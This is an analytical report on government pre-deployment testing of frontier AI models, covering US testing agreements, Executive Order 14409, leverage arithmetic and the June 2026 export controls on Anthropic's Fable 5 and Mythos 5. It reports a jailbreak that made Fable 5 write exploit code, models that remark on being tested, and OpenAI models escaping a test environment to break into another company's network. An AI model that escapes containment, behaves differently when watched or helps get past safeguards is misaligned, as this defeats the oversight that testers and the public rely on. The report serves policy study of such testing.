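# Why some governments get to test frontier AI models before release: hosting the developers versus controlling a large market

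## What governments ask for and what they can bargain with

Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside body to test an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer releases it. Governments most want to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies build. Since 2023 a few governments have gained some pre-deployment access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) work through voluntary memoranda with developers, which neither side can enforce in court. The European Union has passed the AI Act, which sets conditions for selling AI in its market. Most other governments first see a new frontier model when the public does.

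No general rule of international law requires a developer to give a foreign government access to an unreleased model. Access therefore depends on leverage, meaning what a government can do to a developer, or offer it, to make granting access better than refusing. Hosting the developer and controlling a market where it wants to sell give a government different kinds of leverage.

### What access consists of

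Two governments can test the same model before release and see very different things, depending largely on which version the developer supplies. With the most limited access, testers use the public interface as a customer would, only earlier. The refusals and filters stay on, so if the model declines to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or would answer someone who found a way around the refusal. A safeguards-reduced version, in which refusals and filters are weakened or removed, helps considerably in distinguishing between the two. Testers still need the ordinary version to measure how well the safeguards work.

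They may also ask to read the model's reasoning. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers commonly hide some or all of it from customers. Testers who read it can sometimes see that a wrong answer came from a slip in the last step. They may also find remarks about being in a test, which make the model's good behaviour during that test weaker evidence.

The deepest form of access is to the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A government that holds them can run the model on its own machines, even inside a classified network, and can train it further or study its internals. The developer cannot see which questions the government asks. Developers have good reason to resist this, because a thief could copy the weights from a government server. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points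 out that a malicious actor with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often with very little computing power.

How much of this a team can use depends on how long it has to test. In a few days, testers can run question sets they prepared beforehand. Finding out what a model can do with the right tools, or whether a determined attacker can get past its filters, takes longer because it requires trial and error by people who know the subject. According to Ball, developers also update their models' weights almost weekly, so the version a team tests may differ slightly from the one customers get.

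Arrangements also differ in what the developer must do with the findings. It may only have to listen to the testers. A stronger arrangement requires it to reply in writing, to fix specified faults and resubmit the model, or to let the testers publish. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer still decides whether to release the model. A government can stop a release because of a finding only where it has the legal power to hold the release up.

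### Why governments want it early and developers hesitate

Ball lists government testing for national security risks among the safeguards for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. He argues for concentrating on the frontier partly because it gives the state a "preview" of capabilities that many more people, some of them hostile, will soon have. He expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly twelve months. If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, a few weeks' notice gives people time to repair the software that hospitals and power grids run on.

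Much of that value disappears once a model is released. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it, and it cannot recall published weights. Changes are also easier to make before launch, when no customer has yet built a product on the model.

Testing before release can delay a developer's launch, and a rival may launch first. Each outside team also adds people and computers through which the weights, or news of what the model can do, might leak. Engineers have to set up the access, answer the testers' questions and rerun whatever breaks, usually in the weeks when they are busiest. Opening a model to one foreign government also sets a precedent that makes it harder for the company to justify refusing the next one.

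Developers benefit from government testing too. Government scientists may know things about weapons that the law forbids them to share with company staff, and they can check a model against that knowledge. Their tests can also catch a fault the developer missed before it becomes a scandal. If something later goes wrong, it helps the developer to have let the authorities examine the model.

### The bargain in numbers

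These considerations fit into a single inequality. Let *L* be what the developer loses if a government punishes its refusal, and *p* the chance that the government does so and makes the punishment stick. Let *B* be the benefit of the test to the developer and *C* the cost of granting access. The developer grants access when

*p* × *L* + *B* > *C*.

No company calculates this exactly, and motives such as its staff's convictions fit only roughly into *B*. The inequality is still useful for seeing which term a government can change.

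The figures that follow are invented and in millions of dollars. Giving access to one new model costs its developer 20 per government: 10 for delay, 4 for staff and computing, 3 for the risk of leaks (a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 3,000) and 3 for setting a precedent. The first competent outside test is worth 24 to the developer. A second team with similar methods mostly finds what the first team found, so its test is worth 6, and a third is worth 1.5.

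| Invented figures, $ million | Loss if punished (*L*) | Chance of punishment (*p*) | Expected cost of refusing (*p* × *L*) | Adding *B*, if it is the only government asking | Adding *B*, if the three ask in this order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 124 | 124 |
| Large market with a law | 600 | 10% | 60 | 84 | 66 |
| Small state with neither | 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 24.2 | 1.7 |

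Each government's total has to exceed 20. If each were the only one asking, all three would get access, including the small state, because its test is valuable even though its threat is worth almost nothing. When they queue, the small state falls 18.3 short, only because two others came first. The queue barely affects the other two, because most of their total comes from what the developer would lose by refusing them.

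The same arithmetic explains why a developer might want to stop at one or two testers. If each further test is worth a quarter of the one before, the total benefit stays below 32 however many governments take part, while testing by thirty governments would cost the developer 600. Real tests don't overlap this neatly, and a team with a rare speciality could be worth more as the tenth tester than a generalist team as the second. Sharing results would also cut the cost. But a government that can offer only the usefulness of its tests does best by arriving early or by doing something the others cannot.

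How likely punishment has to be depends on the government. The host state would get access with a *p* of just under 1%, even if it were last in the queue. The large market, in second place, needs about 2.3%. The small state, in third place, would not get access even if punishment were certain, because its total would be only 11.5. If its regulator had no staff or no powers, the large market would have a *p* of zero and a total of 6, and would get no access.

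The most important assumption in the second row is that the developer wants to sell in that market. If it has no plans to, the 600 is not at stake, so *L* is zero and it refuses. If it plans to launch there six months after its launch at home, refusing carries no penalty until then, and the regulator has little leverage to demand a test before the first release. A developer might still choose to cooperate early to stay on good terms with a regulator it will have to deal with later.

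Governments can also use offers as leverage. Ball proposes that the law protect developers from damages claims over customers' misuse of their models if the developers opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises. This raises *B* without any threat. Such a promise is worth most from a state whose courts the developer has reason to fear, so it does little to help a small state.

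### Market size, regulatory capacity and hubs

Scholars had studied both sorts of authority before anyone tested a frontier model. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) is named for the European Union's ability to set rules that spread through world commerce without a treaty or other states' cooperation. A company that wants European customers has to meet European standards, and meeting them everywhere is often cheaper than running two production lines.

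*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) lists five conditions for this. The jurisdiction needs a large market, institutions that can enforce its rules and a political preference for strict ones. It has to regulate something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. The company's production must also be hard to divide between markets, for technical, legal or economic reasons. The first four conditions let a jurisdiction regulate companies beyond its borders, and the fifth makes its rules global.

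In her account, which matches the refusal side of the inequality, a foreign producer complies when access to the market is worth more than the cost of adjusting. The value of access differs between companies even when the law and the size of the market are the same. The EU's directive on scrapping old vehicles had little effect on American car makers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, while Korean and Japanese makers with a strong presence there adapted.

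Bradford's condition about mobility favours markets. A company cannot escape a consumer rule by moving its headquarters, because the consumers stay where they are, but it can, at least in principle, escape a host state that way. A frontier developer would have to relocate researchers and data centres as well as its registered office, so a threat to leave would take time to carry out, but it still sets some limit on how hard a host can press.

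A large market gives a government little bargaining power without the capacity to regulate it. Bach and Newman (2005), in *Even Giants Need a Club*, defined regulatory capacity as a jurisdiction's ability to formulate, monitor and enforce market rules. They broke it into expertise, coherence (one agency clearly in charge) and legal authority to impose sanctions, and they multiplied the three, so a jurisdiction that entirely lacks one has no regulatory capacity. In their account, the size of the market determines how large a penalty could be (*L*), while whether anyone expects to suffer it depends on a credible threat of discovery and enforcement (*p*). They were explaining why states change their laws, but many of the penalties they describe fall on foreign firms, so the reasoning applies here too. For AI testing, expertise means having people who can tell when a developer's account of its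 own model is wrong.

Bach and Newman's evidence includes the spread of American securities regulation. In 1980, 11 of the 67 countries with stock exchanges banned insider trading, and by 1998, 83 of 97 did. Yet between 1983 and 1991, when US regulators began to export their rules deliberately, the American market went from almost five times the size of the main European markets to less than twice their size. If influence depended on market size alone, American influence should have faded. Bach and Newman pointed instead to the regulatory capacity of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, meaning its staff, independence and legal powers. Their study covered only securities and data privacy, which is too few policy fields to establish how much capacity matters relative to market size, and they described the later journal version (Bach and Newman 2007) as only a first test of the argument.

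Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this reasoning to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. In their account, a company first decides whether the European market is worth staying in, and then whether to sell the European version elsewhere as well. For the first decision, they estimated the EU's share of the world AI market at no less than 15%, a rough figure based on spending, software sales and GDP. For the second, they looked at whether a rule forces changes early in development, because a company that makes such changes only for Europe has to maintain two separate systems. They thought a Brussels effect was likely for some general-purpose models.

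A duty to submit to testing doesn't fit this scheme well, since it doesn't have to change the product at all. The developer can offer the same model everywhere but release it at different times in different markets. Siegmann and Anderljung briefly mention that firms might take longer to bring products to the EU, which they say could reduce European consumption over time. A late launch of a toy or medical device means that Europeans wait, but a late launch of an AI model would also defeat much of the purpose of pre-deployment testing, because European officials would be testing a model that people elsewhere had been using for months.

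The host state's position resembles one that *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes in finance and communications. Global networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs that most of the traffic has to pass through. A state with jurisdiction over a hub can collect the information that flows through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes the result in terms of bargaining, where an actor exploits its position in a network to gain an advantage over the others in it.

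Farrell and Newman distinguish this from market power, which rests on a state's ability to grant or deny access to its own economy. They also attach a condition, similar to Bach and Newman's, that jurisdiction is useful only to a state with the domestic institutions to exploit it. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both gather information and shut others out. In internet communications, the United States could gather information but lacked the institutions to demand that other states be excluded.

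That study did not cover frontier developers, and its argument fits them imperfectly. Farrell and Newman doubt that it applies to goods that have many suppliers and don't need a network. Only a few companies supply the best models, but customers who can accept slightly weaker ones have alternatives. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) describes Chinese models with published weights as near the frontier and very cheap to obtain. Still, both effects have counterparts in AI. A host government that examines an unreleased model gains information from a company that much of the world depends on. Brookings also reports that in June 2026 a US export-control directive required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, which made the company a chokepoint in the ordinary sense of the word.

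The two kinds of authority differ most in when they apply. If the host state has the necessary laws, it can use its authority over a company at any time, including during training and while only the company's staff use the model, even if the model is never sold abroad. Ball recommends regulating the firm rather than the model partly because rules for a firm can cover everything it develops, for internal or public use. Authority over a market applies only once the company wants to sell there, and the company decides when to do so.

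If that is right, a host state should be able to get early access to models, including those that never go on general sale. A market regulator should get access late, and should have the least success with models that a developer keeps out of its market, including those withheld because the developer considers them dangerous. The United States complicates the comparison because it is both the host and a very large market for the same companies. The effects of hosting and market size can therefore be distinguished by looking at models that are not yet for sale, or are for sale in one place but not another.

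## The United States: testing agreements with companies it hosts

No federal statute requires an American developer to let the government test a model before release. The government has nevertheless had early access to some frontier models since 2024, at first through memoranda with two companies and since May 2026 through agreements with five. An executive order of June 2026 added a second channel, led by security agencies. Both channels are formally voluntary, but how voluntary they are in practice depends on what the government can do to a company that declines, which developers learned a good deal about during 2026.

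### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI the following June, announced separate memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and each company would also study how to measure capabilities and risks, and the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

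Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they also left out other frontier companies and did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

An executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 led to the institute's creation. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, but the institute and its memoranda survived. When the administration renamed the institute in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* nonetheless described the institute's core work as much the same as before,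 testing frontier models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Lutnick's instructions and Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*) that these two partnerships now rested on "updated MOUs". Tom's Hardware described the five companies as every major American frontier developer, although Meta is not among them.

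Testers get fairly deep access. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards, and sometimes versions with none. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of interagency experts.

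By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that developers had not released. The agreements also cover assessments after release, and NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place before release. It also did not say whether testers get access to a model's weights or hidden reasoning, or how long they usually have. The agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so CAISI can report a fault, but the company decides whether to fix it.

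### Executive Order 14409

The day before that announcement, reporters learned that the administration was considering a stricter policy, which Tom's Hardware described as a mandatory review of models before release. The publication named Anthropic's Mythos as the catalyst. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public and given it to selected organisations to look for security vulnerabilities.

Officials then argued for weeks over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be. An earlier version gave the government 90 days with a model, and the White House postponed the signing after industry complained of overregulation, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed a milder order that gave the government up to 30 days.

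Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and then decides, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access under agreed terms on matters such as confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property. The two can then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

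In the order, the 30-day window comes before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", though press accounts usually describe it as 30 days before public release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that public release typically follows the partner phase, so the delay can be longer than 30 days. If the partners had a model to themselves for three weeks, a full 30-day government review would begin 51 days before the public launch.

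Trump assigned the design of this to the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, among others. The order does not mention CAISI, which had been testing unreleased models for the government under agreements with the same companies. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that is dangerously good at biology could fall outside it.

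Section 3(c) is the part that industry wanted. It provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only how officials can use section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever authority other laws already give them. Section 5 also prevents anyone from using the order to claim rights against the government in court, so a developer that thought officials were running a de facto licensing scheme would have to sue under some other law.

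The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, said a voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or 30 days was too short. The order also provided no new funding.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and judges which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, since no such criteria exist.

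### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. Two days later an official told Axios that the agencies had met the deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August White House staff took a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, through the framework (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

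The White House would not publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. The official conceded this but said the administration did not have to broadcast something just because it was unclassified. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to regulating such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

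Outsiders therefore know the contents mostly from unnamed people who attended the briefings. Several told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Officials from various parts of the administration would review each model. During the review, developers and officials would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log everyone who did. The sources could not tell Axios whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

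The framework does not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' sources added that it explicitly places no restrictions on these models after release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) noted that this leaves out the models that worry Washington most, those from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

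Those companies would have had little reason to volunteer anyway. The exclusion matters more for American companies that publish weights, because the United States hosts them and could ask to test their models before release. But officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. The version tested will then resemble the one customers get, but the host state gives up its chance to examine the model during development.

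In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the network of another company, Hugging Face. A review just before launch comes too late to prevent this kind of accident during development.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June 2026, before the framework was in place, the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. Officials had already previewed the model. Lutnick discussed it with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved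 it.

OpenAI agreed. In a memo reported by The Information, Altman told employees that the company had made clear this was not its preferred long-term approach, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The limited release began on 26 June, and the general release followed on 9 July.

Axios' account of the request relies on one unnamed source, who denied that the administration had become more heavy-handed. The source said officials acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Commerce Department moved against Anthropic that month, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain why the cooperation started. That fear may still have affected OpenAI's response to the request, since Anthropic, its main rival, had by then been without its two newest models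 for almost two weeks because of a government directive.

Formally, the decision was OpenAI's, since the administration's position in section 3(c) is that developers are free to release a model without permission. But if Lutnick really was waiting for every relevant office to approve GPT-5.6, the company was going through something close to preclearance, three weeks after Trump had signed an order disclaiming it. Unlike a company under formal preclearance, OpenAI could have refused without breaking any rule in the order, though it would then have had to guess what the government might do under other laws.

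### What Washington holds over a developer

The federal government's most ordinary source of leverage is its purchasing. Fenwick, a law firm that advises technology companies, observes that the government is a significant customer for many of the developers it invites to volunteer. Those developers have reason to consider their government sales even if officials make no threats.

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Tom's Hardware traced the dispute to limits on autonomous weapons. Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave government users six months to phase out Anthropic's tools. A federal judge later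 called the designation "Orwellian", and in May two lawsuits were still open.

This dispute was unrelated to pre-deployment testing. Anthropic kept its agreement with CAISI and renegotiated it during the dispute, so neither side seems to have wanted to give up the tests. But the dispute showed other developers that the administration would use severe measures against an American company that refused its terms. That raises the chance of punishment for any refusal (*p* in the previous section's inequality). The judge's reaction weakens the threat, because it suggests that a court may overturn such a penalty.

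Export controls take effect faster. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone within hours of the June 2026 directive against foreign use of the models. In August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask what legal authority it had for such restrictions.

*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, includes a question from the senators about officials requiring a developer, formally or informally, to change a model or face an export control or other penalty. The senators did not claim to have proof of this. If officials do negotiate this way, the tests are voluntary only in the sense that the company can choose a penalty over cooperation.

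Congress could also make testing compulsory. The Congressional Research Service lists one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would mandate evaluation of certain models before deployment. It also lists a discussion draft that would set out security testing for frontier models. A developer that expects a strict law has a reason to make the voluntary scheme look adequate.

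The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, made a similar argument from the government's side in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, he said that without a framework the public trusted, "535 legislators" might write regulation that could kill the industry. That threat had become slightly more credible by then, because voters had just elected Democratic majorities, as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reported. A bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

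Not all developers oppose a stronger testing office. In June 2026, a few weeks before its own restricted launch, OpenAI called for CAISI to be strengthened. A single competent office with published methods might well suit a large company better than requests from several officials at once, and it would put the same burden on rivals.

It is hard to say how much of the access comes from threats. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, before the designation, the export controls or the GPT-5.6 request, so none of those can explain why they signed. It seems more likely that they signed because the tests benefited them, and perhaps because they wanted to head off legislation.

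With the invented figures used earlier, a host state can get access if the developer expects even a slightly less than 1% chance of punishment. By the second half of 2026, a developer that had seen what happened to Anthropic that year would probably have put the chance much higher. But none of the documented penalties followed a refusal to let CAISI test a model, so nobody has seen how the government would respond to one.

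### CAISI's weak position

As of May 2026, CAISI, which built up most of this testing, had no permanent basis in law because Congress had not passed any of the proposals to establish it by statute. This administration or a later one could close it or move its work elsewhere.

In April the government hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run it. He had moved across the country and given up Anthropic equity to take the job. Officials pushed him out after four days, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has also served as acting director since then.

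CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). On that budget, it would struggle to test every new model from five companies thoroughly, even if the companies gave it everything it asked for.

Other parts of the government have also competed with CAISI. In June, Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new executive order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office made the GPT-5.6 request later that month. Some in the administration complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

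CAISI was expected to continue testing internally, but governments without their own access to the models could use only its published reports. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and they had not resumed by early November.

By October the administration had renamed the body again, and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News reported in November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political staff might alter or mute the center's findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money.

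It was still relevant in October, when it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and evaluation. The practices drew on its experience of running secure tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The United States falls short on each of Bach and Newman's three components of regulatory capacity: expertise, coherence and the legal authority to punish. CAISI has expertise, but it is spread thin. Coherence is poor because at least four agencies and several White House offices are involved in reviewing models. The government has no legal authority to punish a developer for refusing a test. Since Bach and Newman multiply the three components, the American score for compulsory testing would be zero.

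The US government still gets access, partly because its strongest threats come from departments whose main work is something else. The Pentagon buys software and the Commerce Department controls exports, so both can hurt a developer without a testing law. These powers can get a model to the testers, but they don't provide the staff, time or agreed methods for testing it. Although the United States hosts the companies, it has funded its main testing body less generously than Britain funds its own.

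### China's compulsory filing

China, the other state that hosts developers near the frontier, has binding rules that apply before launch. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Most general chatbots fit this description.

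The assessment follows rules from 2018. The provider may carry it out itself or hire a third party, and must submit the report before the service launches. Separate rules on algorithms require the filing within ten working days after launch, but in practice regulators have expected generative services to register before opening to the public.

Neither duty guarantees that a government scientist runs the model. Article 19 comes closer by requiring providers to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give technical support. The aims also differ from CAISI's. Article 4 begins with the duty to uphold core socialist values, so much of the scrutiny concerns what a model will say about politics.

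The trigger for China's Measures is also closer to a market regulator's than to a host's. Article 2 applies the Measures to services offered to the public within mainland China and exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A Chinese developer that keeps a powerful model for its own staff therefore does not have to complete an assessment or filing under them. CAISI cannot compel anyone, and it has tested unreleased American models because their developers agreed to supply them.

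## June 2026: Washington cuts off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos models with selected partners. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreigners from both. Hosting developers had previously mattered because it helped Washington see new models early, but Washington had now used it to stop foreigners from using a model.

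### From release to restoration

The government had already tested Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company, the US government, AISI and several private organisations attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's review had raised no significant concerns. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved the launch.

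Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, then found a narrower way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. Officials later claimed that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

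At 1:15 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models. The company asked what the problem was. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance.

The order took effect immediately. It covered foreigners in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own staff, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

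| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General release | Release to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Licence required for all foreign nationals; Anthropic disables the model worldwide | The same |
| 26 June | No change | Commerce drops the licence requirement for organisations on its list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | Commerce withdraws the controls |
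| 1 July | Available again worldwide | Available to approved US organisations; Anthropic still in talks with the government about other partners |

Accounts of when the controls ended differ, probably because Commerce eased them in two steps. Lutnick's letter of 26 June eased them in part. His statement of 30 June, which appears in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, named both models and said that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the same date. In mid-July S&P Global (2026) still described the restriction as "partially reversed", which fits the 26 June letter but not the 30 June statement.

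The controls therefore lasted 18 days, but lifting them did not immediately restore every user's access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, although a licence was no longer required.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The main export-control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. For example, a chip company may need a licence to show a design to a foreign engineer in its California office.

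BIS can also send a single company a confidential letter saying that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that Commerce has regularly used these "is-informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that such a letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. That helps explain how Commerce could act in an afternoon.

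Lutnick cited two powers. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert quoted in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* said Commerce had never used it before. The second covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found no precedent for using those grounds to restrict every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

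It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS authority over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have that authority.

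Commerce could reply that a determined user can extract some of what makes the model valuable through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this probably wouldn't persuade a court. The rules on deemed exports cover source code but exclude object code, the version that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code an export, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a chatbot's answers one. The government has a better case when Anthropic's foreign employees work directly with the weights, since the weights are the technology itself.

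On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House questioned whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute sets out for emerging technologies. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, also asked whether other models with the same capability remained unrestricted.

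Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. Even a good legal argument would not have helped Anthropic much in the short run, because it lost its two newest models within hours and a lawsuit can take months.

### The security case

The government had reason to worry about the models themselves. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If a jailbreak gave Fable 5's users the same capabilities, anyone with an account could use them, including a foreign intelligence service. Such services already use American models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially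 available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Mayer Brown has doubts about the law but accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence using these models had a factual basis.

Amazon's finding is weaker support for the directive. When Anthropic repeated the tests, several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the same exploit. If those results are right, foreigners barred from Fable 5 because of this jailbreak could still get almost everything it offered from other models.

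Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. It says CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that both sets were extremely strong, but this is also Anthropic's account. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and he referred questions about that analysis to CAISI. Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of something worse.

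To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

### Conditions on the company and its partners

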